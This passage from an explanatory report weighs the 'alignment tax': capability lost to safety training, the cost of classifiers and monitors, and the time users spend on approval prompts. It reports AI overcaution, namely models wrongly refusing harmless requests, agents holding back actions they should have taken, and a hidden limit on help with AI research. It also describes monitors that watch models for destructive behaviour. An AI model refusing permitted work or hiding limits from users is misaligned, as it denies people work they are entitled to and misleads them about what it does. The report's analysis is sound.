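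The headline result is less informative. When the researchers trained Qwen on example answers and then on preferences, projection raised its "average gain" from 33.98% to 42.74%. The average gain is the mean percentage change across ten tests, four of them about safety, so a test with very low scores can dominate it. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, Qwen scored 3.33% at the start, 0.53% after ordinary training and 3.03% with projection. This 2.5-point difference accounts for about 7.5 points of the 8.8-point improvement in the average. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

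SAVeR², published in November 2026, combines a similar projection with reinforcement learning for reasoning models. It changes a safety update only when the update conflicts with reasoning, and it also trains the model on ordinary reasoning problems. The table gives average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge for three sizes of a DeepSeek model.

| Model size | General score before | General score after | Change | Safety score before and after |
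|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | +1.45 | 30.98 to 82.66 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | −0.68 | 44.03 to 92.80 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | +0.49 | 65.80 to 94.28 |

These changes are very small next to the safety gains, but they don't show that the alignment tax is gone. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, a drop that the average doesn't show. The 671-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. The mathematical argument for the method covers only small training steps and the reasoning problems used in training, so it can't guarantee a customer's coding results.

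General scores, such as those for mathematics and coding, also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused 4.67% of harmless requests in three tests designed to provoke mistaken refusals. The SAVeR² version whose safety scores match the main results refused 47.67%. Training on harmless examples reduced this to 22.33%, with a small loss of safety.

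Developers can also start safety training earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and included invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text. They then described risky situations to the models and asked them to choose between a safe action and a harmful one. The share of harmful choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

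After the same later training, average accuracy on seven general tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% for the model that saw the documents throughout, and 47% for the one that saw them only near the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, though accuracy on physical common sense was 55% for the model that saw the documents throughout, compared with 66% for the ordinary model. Each model took about 20,000 processor-hours to train, so the team trained each one only once, and some of the difference could be due to chance.

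### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can reverse a result, as in the experiment on s1.1-32B. The SafeChain version scored 7.09 points lower than the reasoning model just before safety training, but 15.55 points higher than the earlier chat model. The second figure includes the benefit of reasoning training, so it would be misleading as a measure of the capability lost in safety training. The brief-refusal version scored lower than both baselines.

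Researchers usually use a raw pretrained model as the baseline when they want to measure the effect of everything that follows pretraining. The comparisons for GPT-3 and Gemma 4 do this, so they measure the combined effect of training for helpfulness, formatting, conversation and safety. InstructGPT's training put helpfulness first, and the model gave several tips when asked how to steal from a shop without getting caught. Its losses on standard tests were an alignment tax in the general sense, but they are poor evidence of how much capability a model loses when it is trained to refuse requests.

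The best baseline for measuring the capability lost to safety training alone is a model with the same training except for the safety examples. Such a model is often unavailable outside the company that made it, so researchers commonly start from a released chat model and add more safety training, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues did. Their Llama baseline already scored 56.59 for resisting harmful requests, so it had probably lost some capability to safety training before the experiment began.

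A third option is to take a finished model and remove its refusals. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used models that other people had altered this way, by locating a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing and editing the parameters to suppress it. The method lets researchers study a large released model whose maker never published an unsafe version. But it can underestimate the tax, because the editing may damage the model in other ways, which makes the safe version look better, and because it can't restore a skill that safety training erased.

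For the coding-assistant company, the baseline is still the model it would otherwise ship, including any safety training its supplier has already done.

### Poorer answers as well as refusals

A safety-trained model may refuse harmless requests, which is easy to count, but it may also answer them less well. Yoon and colleagues looked for both effects in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 27 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used harmless questions that sound dangerous, because ordinary questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. The questions came from three collections, with 100 from each in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini compared each answer with one from the version of the model without refusals and chose the more helpful one.

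The researchers define "safety cost" as the share of comparisons that the version without refusals won. If the judge always chose a winner, 50% would mean no difference, so a safety cost of 60% doesn't mean that answers became 60% worse. They compared the safety cost in each language with that in English.

Safety training generally reduced capability more in other languages than in English, and often gave users of those languages weaker protection. Across the four models, the loss in Chinese ranged from 6.0 points smaller than in English to 16.1 points larger. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 lost more capability outside English, although their makers emphasise support for many languages. Qwen3 lost little in some languages, largely because its safety training had little effect there.

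On the collection of questions closest to the boundary of what a model should refuse, refusals explained most of the differences between languages. On the other two collections, the differences in refusals were close to zero in most cases, but the differences in helpfulness remained. In those cases the safety-trained model usually answered, but less helpfully. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasons for a preference when both versions had answered. Practical usefulness and breadth of coverage were the most common, followed by accuracy and clarity. These are one AI system's explanations of another's choices, so the ranking of reasons is weaker evidence than the comparisons.

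Counting refusals would miss other losses too. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites evidence that alignment training makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are right. The model's answers also become less varied, which is a disadvantage for someone who wants ten different ideas.

Models sometimes still encode the answers they refuse to give. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused a sensitive question, they looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the survey average, these hidden answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers models gave openly to sensitive questions.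 When they suppressed the pattern linked to refusals, the models gave the hidden answers.

The difference is small and rests on only 29 sensitive questions, but it matters for choosing a repair. Better-targeted refusal examples may restore an answer that safety training only suppressed, but if the training overwrote a skill, the developer has to teach it again or use an earlier version of the model.

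### When the aligned model is the better product

Training can lower a model's benchmark scores while making it much better for users, as it did with InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

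The test scores and the judges' ratings could differ because they were based on different tasks. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A loss in reading comprehension mattered little to someone who wanted a product description. For those customers the alignment tax was negative, especially since the judges preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, which costs much more to run.

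This is strong evidence that alignment training can improve a raw model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of adding refusals to a model that already follows instructions. The judges were also paid contractors rating customers' prompts, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### From small open models to frontier models

Most of the controlled experiments use open models because outsiders can retrain them. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages measured on them don't transfer directly. Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that the same alignment prompt made small models worse at coding and large models better, so even the direction of the effect can change with size.

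The training in these experiments is also much cruder than a large developer's. The training on brief refusals that halved a model's reasoning score took ten minutes on eight processors. A company that saw such a result before release would change the data and try again. Academic experiments of this kind probably overstate the alignment tax in a carefully developed product, but they show what can go wrong when a customer adds quick safety training to an open model.

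Limited evidence suggests that larger models lose less capability. The 671-billion-parameter SAVeR² model lost 1.34 points on MMLU, its only reported test of general ability. Zahraei and colleagues found almost no extra refusals on sensitive questions in OpenAI's GPT-5, which also answered those questions more accurately than any other model they tested. Extra refusals increased with successive stages of alignment training, but had no significant link to size among 17 models of known size. GPT-5's result may therefore be due more to how OpenAI trained it than to its size. The test used survey questions, so it doesn't show whether safety training affected the model's coding.

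System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, could provide better figures, but they usually describe only the finished model. Measuring a performance tax also requires scores from a version without the safety training. Comparing two companies' cards doesn't isolate the tax, because the models differ in much more than safety. Ulurmak and Kurban also found that developers use different tests, judges and numbers of attempts, with no common standard covering several aspects of safety. A business customer can ask its supplier for scores with and without the safety training, or test the supplier's old and new versions on its own work.

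### Converting lost accuracy into computing

A loss of 4 points has no obvious price. Leike suggests in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developers ask how much extra computing the safer model needs to get back to the old score. One way to spend it is best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces several answers and the system keeps the best. If each answer costs the same, the extra computing is:

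share of tasks × (number of answers − 1)

Best-of-two on every task doubles the computing, which is a 100% tax. Best-of-four on a tenth of tasks needs three extra answers for each of those tasks, so the tax is 30%. Leike gives 40% because he multiplies the tenth by four, which would be right if the system threw away the first answer and produced four new ones. If the first answer counts as one of the four, the tax is 30%, which is consistent with his figure for best-of-two.

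The conversion assumes that the system can recognise the best answer among several attempts. This is easier for code, because the system can run tests on it, than for an essay, which another model may have to judge, and that takes more compute. Extra attempts also do little for a skill the model has lost completely.

Suppose the invented company trains its model to recognise risky commands for the approval step, and the share of programming tasks it solves falls from 80% to 76%. The assistant can try again when a subscriber's tests fail, and the number of retries needed to recover the 4 points depends on how often second attempts succeed. If they succeed 76% of the time, like first attempts, the assistant has to retry about 5.3% of tasks. But a model tends to fail again on tasks it has already failed. If only 20% of second attempts succeed, the assistant has to retry 20% of tasks.

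With an invented computing bill of $3 million a year, the tax is between about $158,000 and $600,000 a year, equal to the revenue from roughly 660 to 2,500 subscribers. The readable log doesn't change the model's parameters, so its performance tax should be close to zero. The company could also build the approval step outside the model, using fixed rules to pick out risky commands. If the rules catch nearly as many risky commands, the company would avoid most of this cost.

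## Measuring the running cost of safeguards and wrongly refused requests

A safeguard built outside the model doesn't change the model's skills, but it must run every time someone uses the product. It may check the request before the model answers, the answer as the model writes it, or an action, such as deleting a file, before the assistant carries it out. The checker can be a set of fixed rules, a classifier (a model trained to sort content, here into harmful and harmless) or a larger language model that reads the whole exchange.

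### What to record

Three quantities describe the running cost of a check:

- extra computing = cost of the checks ÷ cost of running the model without them
- extra waiting time = response time with the checks − response time without them
- false refusal rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) requires reasonable values for all three before a safeguard is used in a real product.

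How long a safety check makes the user wait depends on what it checks. A check on the request can delay the first word of the answer. A check on the answer can run while the model is still writing, so the user may not notice it unless it stops the text partway through. A check on actions delays each action, and the delays add up when an assistant takes hundreds of actions to finish a job.

*GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, records the mean time and mean cost of processing each item. Mean cost is suitable for estimating a computing bill, but mean time can hide long waits. If a check adds 0.1 seconds to 99 requests and 10 seconds to one, the mean delay is about 0.2 seconds. A company should also record the wait for the slowest 1% of requests.

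### What monitoring adds to the computing bill

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put the computing needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used for the inference it covers, meaning the running of a trained model. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or destructive behaviour.

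The 20% figure is a poor guide to the cost of safeguarding a consumer product. An OpenAI spokesperson described it as an internal research cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The system monitors powerful models that use tools during training and testing, and OpenAI was worried enough about them to pause some training for two weeks. OpenAI also warned that the cost varies substantially between workloads. The percentage applies only to the computing being monitored, so if a company monitored half of its inference at this rate, its total inference bill would rise by 10%.

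Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block customers' requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on its Claude models. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules on what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic has a model write examples that follow or break the rules, then trains the classifiers on them.

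The early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then specified many more categories of harmless content, reset the blocking thresholds and used a smaller model as the checker. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused 0.38 percentage points more conversations than the unguarded model and used 23.7% more computing for inference. The refusal figure represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. The false-positive rate was higher, at about 1.74%, when the improved method used the prototype's rules, which weren't limited to chemistry.

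Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a much cheaper successor, which adds about 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A cheap check screens everything, and only the exchanges it flags go to an expensive one:

average cost = cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check

In an intermediate version, the first check cost about a third as much as the second and sent about 10% of traffic to it. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second check on everything. Escalation also reduces mistakes, because a false alarm at the first check triggers the second check instead of a refusal.

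The final version replaces the first check with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

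| System | Computing, relative to the older system | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The table supports the claimed saving in computing, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure of 1%. The percentage depends on the model being guarded, because the same checker is a smaller share of the cost of running a more expensive model.

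Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the improvement, because the older figure counts conversations, the newer one counts queries, and the two classifiers covered different weapons. In the table, the older system refused 0.073%, so the drop is about 32%. The final version also refused more than the intermediate one. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the false refusal rate is probably a little lower.

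These rates depend partly on the threshold a classifier's maker chooses, which is the score an exchange must reach before the system blocks it. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats. A supplier that quotes a low refusal rate should therefore also report how much harmful content gets through at that threshold.

### Counting false refusals

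The standard tests for wrongful refusals include harmless questions that sound dangerous, so refusing any of them is a mistake. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2024, is much larger, and its OR-Bench-Hard subset contains the questions closest to those a model should refuse.

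A model's refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports the share of prompts that a model refuses fully or partially. If a model refuses 6 of 100 prompts outright and answers 4 only in part, its rate is 10% by this method and 6% if only full refusals count. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology questions, records partial answers separately, so readers can calculate the rate either way.

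Measuring false refusals also requires a way to recognise refusals. Searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" takes little computation, but it misses unusual wording. A classifier that labels text safe or unsafe is unsuitable because a refusal is itself safe text. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used such a classifier on versions of Google's Gemma model, and it usually gave a lower false refusal rate than phrase matching did. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, had two models from different companies judge each reply and counted a refusal only when both agreed.

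Leading models now wrongly refuse very few XSTest prompts. The 2025 paper that pools full and partial refusals lists scores equivalent to a false refusal rate of 12% for Claude 3.5. In August 2026, Jordan found rates between 0.4% and 2.8% for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The methods differ, so the size of the fall is approximate. Rates were far higher on OR-Bench-Hard, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the prompts itself and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4%.

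Nearly three-quarters of the lost answers on that test came from the filter around the model. A company that tests only the model's written replies would miss those losses. It should also run each prompt several times, because Jordan found some prompts that the same model refused on some runs and answered on others.

A low false refusal rate means little if the model refuses nothing. *RefusalBench* therefore subtracts the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on prompts with possible dangerous uses. A model that separates the two perfectly scores 1, and one that refuses both at the same rate scores 0. The same subtraction helps interpret the figures in *BioFirewall* (2026), which asked models to screen biological sequences and counted how often they declined to engage.

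| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 0.70 |

Haiku 4.5 has the lowest false refusal rate but no protection of this kind. Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxins than Sonnet 5 but wrongly refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences.

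Checks on actions produce false refusals too. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) gives models workplace scenarios in which an AI agent is about to act, and has them decide whether it should proceed or hold. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models held back in 28.1% of cases when they should have proceeded, and proceeded in only 1.0% of cases when they should have held. Wrongly holding back an action is the more relevant kind of false refusal for a coding assistant, although the benchmark's scenarios are deliberately difficult.

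### From test scores to ordinary traffic

A score on borderline prompts greatly overstates how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because ordinary users seldom ask borderline questions. The rate in real traffic is a weighted average:

overall rate = share borderline × rate on borderline requests + share ordinary × rate on ordinary requests

Suppose 1% of a product's harmless requests are as borderline as those in OR-Bench-Hard, and the system blocks 24% of them along with 0.01% of the rest. It then wrongly refuses about 0.25% of all harmless requests, roughly a hundredth of the 24% rate on the test. Developers already allow for this gap. When Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds, they accepted up to 5 percentage points of extra refusals on OR-Bench but only 0.5 points on ordinary multi-turn conversations.

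For specialists, the average understates how often requests are refused. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, which intervened in under 5% of sessions overall. But the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A biologist could therefore get a much less useful product than a novelist for the same subscription price. Calculating the rate separately for each large group of customers is worthwhile, especially if one group brings in much of the revenue.

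A company can measure its own false refusal rate by running a new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs on a month of real queries in such a "shadow deployment". If people review a random sample of the flagged requests, the rate is approximately the share of traffic flagged times the share of reviewed requests that prove harmless. For example, if the filter flags 0.5% of traffic and 450 of 500 reviewed requests are harmless, the rate is about 0.45%. This takes much less reviewing than looking for rare mistakes in a sample of all traffic.

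### Partial answers and weaker models

Instead of refusing a request, a system can explain the topic in general terms and leave out the dangerous details. This is useful to a student but perhaps not to a professional. Yoon and colleagues found that partial answers reduce the number of refusals but don't fully prevent the loss of usefulness.

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a weaker model answers it instead. At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said that it had set the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

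The published figure of under 5% of sessions is hard to convert into a false refusal rate because it includes requests that the filter was right to flag, and a session may contain many requests. If 5% of sessions are affected, sessions average 20 requests, and each affected session has one flagged request, the filter flags 0.25% of requests. But according to Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch until the user changes it back. If the first request triggers the switch and the user doesn't switch back, all 20 answers come from the weaker model. The share of answers affected could therefore range from 0.25% to 5%.

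The rate has also moved a great deal since launch, in both directions:

- At the end of June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier and warned that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.
- In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches. At launch the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology.
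- In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised users of Claude Code, its coding tool, about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

Without the starting rates, a customer can't tell from these percentages how many interruptions remain. Part of the September improvement came from a change of policy, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. A filter that permits more kinds of request will intervene less often even if it is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

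The September release allows a rare direct comparison of the same model under different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1 and is available only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of the difference may be chance, but Anthropic says the safeguards' interventions probably lowered Fable's scores. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which has lighter safeguards and scored 52.3%.

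Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguard interventions. This is one businessman's account, and it doesn't include figures for how many users left. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and sometimes changed to Opus 4.8 partway through. The change appeared in a separate log and not in the response, so a developer who read only the responses could have credited one model with the other's work.

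The strongest reaction was to a limit that users couldn't see. Fable 5 initially gave weaker help with research on building advanced language models, without telling the user. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company promised to make the limit visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden limit makes false refusals look rarer, because users can't report what they don't know about. A visible switch can annoy people too, as it did when ChatGPT users protested at OpenAI's rerouting.

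Switching models can also affect what the customer pays. Under Anthropic's current rules, whether the customer pays for a blocked request depends on its category and on whether the answer had already begun. The customer also pays for the weaker model's answer. The checks cover all of the model's input, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. For a business that pays by use, the charges from false refusals are part of the alignment tax.

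### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose the invented coding-assistant company spends $500,000 a month on computing, half of it on the programming tasks used in the earlier estimate for retries. A checker that adds 5% would cost $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, which equals the annual revenue from 1,250 subscribers. A two-stage design that adds 1% would cost $5,000 a month, and a checker that adds 20%, the figure OpenAI reports for its research, would cost $100,000 a month.

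The company's 100,000 subscribers send 20 million harmless requests a month, also an invented figure. If the checker wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, it blocks 100,000 requests, an average of one per subscriber. But the mistakes won't be spread evenly. If they all fell on 5,000 subscribers who manage servers and databases, each would have 20 harmless requests blocked a month.

Suppose another 2,000 requests a month are harmful and the checker catches 95% of them, or 1,900. It then blocks 101,900 requests in total. Although the checker handles 99.5% of all requests correctly, 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

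The cause is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. Here it is about 1 in 10,000, so even a small error rate on the huge harmless group produces more blocks than a high detection rate on the tiny harmful group. In general:

harmless share of blocks = f × H ÷ (f × H + d × B)

H is the number of harmless requests, B the number of harmful ones, f the false refusal rate and d the share of harmful requests that the checker catches. In the table, H is 20 million and d is 95% throughout.

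| Harmful requests a month | False refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 100,000 | 1,900 | 98% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 10,000 | 1,900 | 84% |
| 200,000 | 0.5% | 100,000 | 190,000 | 34% |

Even if the company cut false refusals tenfold, a large majority of blocked requests would still be harmless. The company would need a false refusal rate below about 0.01% to bring that share down to half. The same checker performs far better where harmful requests are common, as in the last row, so a supplier's figure from a test with many harmful prompts is little help in predicting how the checker will perform in a product that receives few of them.

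Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a checker. With 2,000 harmful requests a month, a checker that blocked nothing would be right 99.99% of the time, more often than this one, and would prevent no harm. Despite the 98% figure, the checker may still be worth using, depending on how much harm it prevents. The 100,000 interruptions might be justified if each of the 1,900 harmful requests it blocks would have wiped a customer's database, but not if most would have deleted a temporary file.

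The company can reduce wrong refusals by sending all 101,900 flagged requests to a second, more careful check. If that check clears 90% of the harmless requests and still stops 95% of the harmful ones, the system blocks 10,000 harmless requests and 1,805 harmful ones. This avoids 90,000 wrong refusals but lets through 95 harmful requests that would otherwise have been blocked. Even if the second check used as much computing as answering the request, it would add only about $2,500 a month, because it runs on one request in 200.

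With the planned approval step, a false alarm briefly interrupts the subscriber, who still gets an answer as long as they are there to reply.

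## Measuring the time and attention users give up

Answering an approval prompt takes a few seconds, but that time is the subscriber's, so it never appears in the company's accounts. To include it in the alignment tax, the company has to measure it inside the product.

### Ways to measure the burden

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per hour | How often the product interrupts people | How long each interruption lasts and whether it comes at a bad moment |
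| Seconds per prompt | How long people take to answer | The time they need to get back to what they were doing |
| Tasks abandoned | Work that people gave up at a prompt | Whether they were right to stop, since some of those tasks were dangerous |
| Features switched off | How many people found the burden too great | People who put up with it or can't find the setting |
| Prompts approved without reading | How much of the protection exists only on paper | Nothing in principle, but a usage log can't record it directly |

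Multiplying the first two measures gives the time people spend answering prompts, but it leaves out the time when work has stopped because nobody is there to answer. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away. If the agent stops two minutes after its user leaves for lunch, a prompt that takes five seconds to answer can delay the work by an hour.

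Approvals that people give without reading the prompt are the hardest to measure. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because most prompts concern harmless actions. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer still approves 99.9% of commands. Researchers get better evidence by timing how long people take to answer, asking them afterwards what a prompt was about, or slipping a dangerous command into a test and counting how many people approve it.

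### Why people stop reading

Habituation is the tendency to stop noticing something that happens often. Each time a warning appears and nothing bad follows, the user learns that clicking "yes" is safe, until the click becomes automatic. A false alarm therefore takes seconds of the user's time now and reduces the attention they give to a later warning that matters.

Security tasks also compete with one another for people's effort. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The answers depended on the personal burden of following a rule and what the employee would gain from it. The researchers concluded that people have a limited budget of effort for compliance and comply less once they exceed it. Seventeen interviews can't show how large that budget is. *Comply or die is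 dead*, a later study of 126 employees' reasons for breaking security rules, also points to a conflict between security and productive work.

If users have limited time and attention for prompts, the burden of a new one depends on how many they already face. Adding an approval step may make users less careful about the password warnings they used to read. A company can reduce this effect by removing an old prompt when it adds a new one.

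### Herley's argument that ignoring advice can be rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, compared the effort of following the advice with the harm it could prevent:

advice is worthwhile if effort < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

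If an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up, the average user loses 6 minutes a year, or about one second a day. Security advice that takes each user longer than that to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, the use of fake websites to steal passwords. He estimated that 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim spent 10 hours clearing up, the average loss was 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much. For 180 million American adults online, with time valued at twice the minimum wage, checking would cost $15.9 billion a year and clearing up $96 million. Adding the $60 million a year that he estimated phishers stole hardly changes the comparison.

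Certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a website's identity, looked even worse. Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm and concluded that practically all were false alarms.

The phishing result depends heavily on the assumption that users spend a minute a day checking addresses. The break-even point is about 11 seconds a month, so someone who checks an address only before typing a bank password might roughly break even. Herley wanted security experts to measure actual harm, drop outdated advice and aim the rest at the people most at risk. He didn't recommend that users ignore all advice.

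One objection is that phishing is rare partly because people take care. Schneier (2009) endorsed Herley's argument in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*, a post on his security blog, and a reader replied that phishing would become more lucrative and more common if users weren't taught to take care. The reader offered no data, but the logic is sound, because the benefit of a precaution depends on how much harm there would be without it. Even so, the objection probably doesn't justify asking users to spend a minute a day on precautions. For that minute to save as much time as it takes, phishing would have to catch about 61% of users every year. The objection matters more for precautions that take little time, where a modest rise in attacks could reverse the result.

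Another reply is that an average hides differences between users. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, gave online workers a simulated bank account containing up to $5 of real money. They told each worker the chance that a simulated hack would empty the account (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much protection entering a code from a text message at every login would give. They then compared the money the codes would protect with the value of the worker's time.

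Slightly more than half of the workers made the choice that was better for them. This is weak evidence that users are rational, because choosing at random between the two options would have done about as well. The differences by risk and experience are more informative. At medium risk, 58% chose well the first time and 69% the second, while those at the lowest risk did much worse than those at the highest. Redmiles and colleagues also calculated that pressing everyone to use the codes could waste more than it saved, whereas persuading only people with high risks or low costs could produce a gain. Outside the experiment, users seldom know their risk so exactly, which makes the choice harder.

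Herley's method works for any safety feature that takes users' time, as long as the harm counted includes losses to people other than the user. When a coding assistant leaks a customer database, for example, most of the victims never saw the prompt.

### How Microsoft cut the prompts in Windows

Windows Vista, released in 2007, had a safety feature called User Account Control, which many users hated. Before a program could change the system, for example by installing software or turning off the firewall, the screen dimmed and the user had to approve the change.

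Ben Fathi's *User Account Control*, which Microsoft published in October 2008, contains unusually full data on Windows Vista's security prompts. Half of all sessions (the time from logging on to logging off, up to 24 hours) included at least one prompt in Vista's first months, and a third did after the first major update. Over roughly the same period, the number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149.

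The second figure fell by 78% but the first by only about a third, so counting the programs that cause prompts would greatly overstate the relief to users. Frequently used programs matter far more than rarely used ones, and Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Some of the improvement came from people installing fewer programs as their computers got older, rather than from better software.

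Microsoft's engineers reduced the number of prompts by tracking their causes. According to Microsoft, test copies of Vista recorded which programs triggered prompts, and the team reviewed the data every week before the release. For some older programs, it wrote small compatibility fixes, such as one that made Vista appear to a program as Windows XP so that the program would keep working. Outside developers rewrote many other programs so that they no longer needed full control of the computer. These rewrites were a lasting security benefit, but they in effect depended on annoying Vista's users with prompts.

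Fewer prompts didn't make people more selective. Users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the update. They may have kept clicking out of habit, or the remaining prompts may have been for changes they wanted; the approval rate doesn't show which. A laboratory test supports the first explanation, since only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a Vista prompt. With new designs that showed where a file came from and asked a clearer question, 83% could.

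For Windows 7, Microsoft also changed when the prompts appeared. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* (January 2009) describes four settings, from asking about every system change to never asking. The new default asked when a program tried to change the system but not when the user changed a Windows setting. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* lists tasks that no longer triggered a prompt, such as installing Windows updates and pairing Bluetooth devices. Computerworld reported that Microsoft, based on its own testing, expected 29% fewer prompts than in Vista. The new default was less safe because Windows now had to distinguish a user changing a setting from malicious software imitating the user.

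### How design changed the response to browser warnings

By 2013, laboratory studies had convinced many security experts that people ignore browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this against records of 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings from users who had agreed to share data. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

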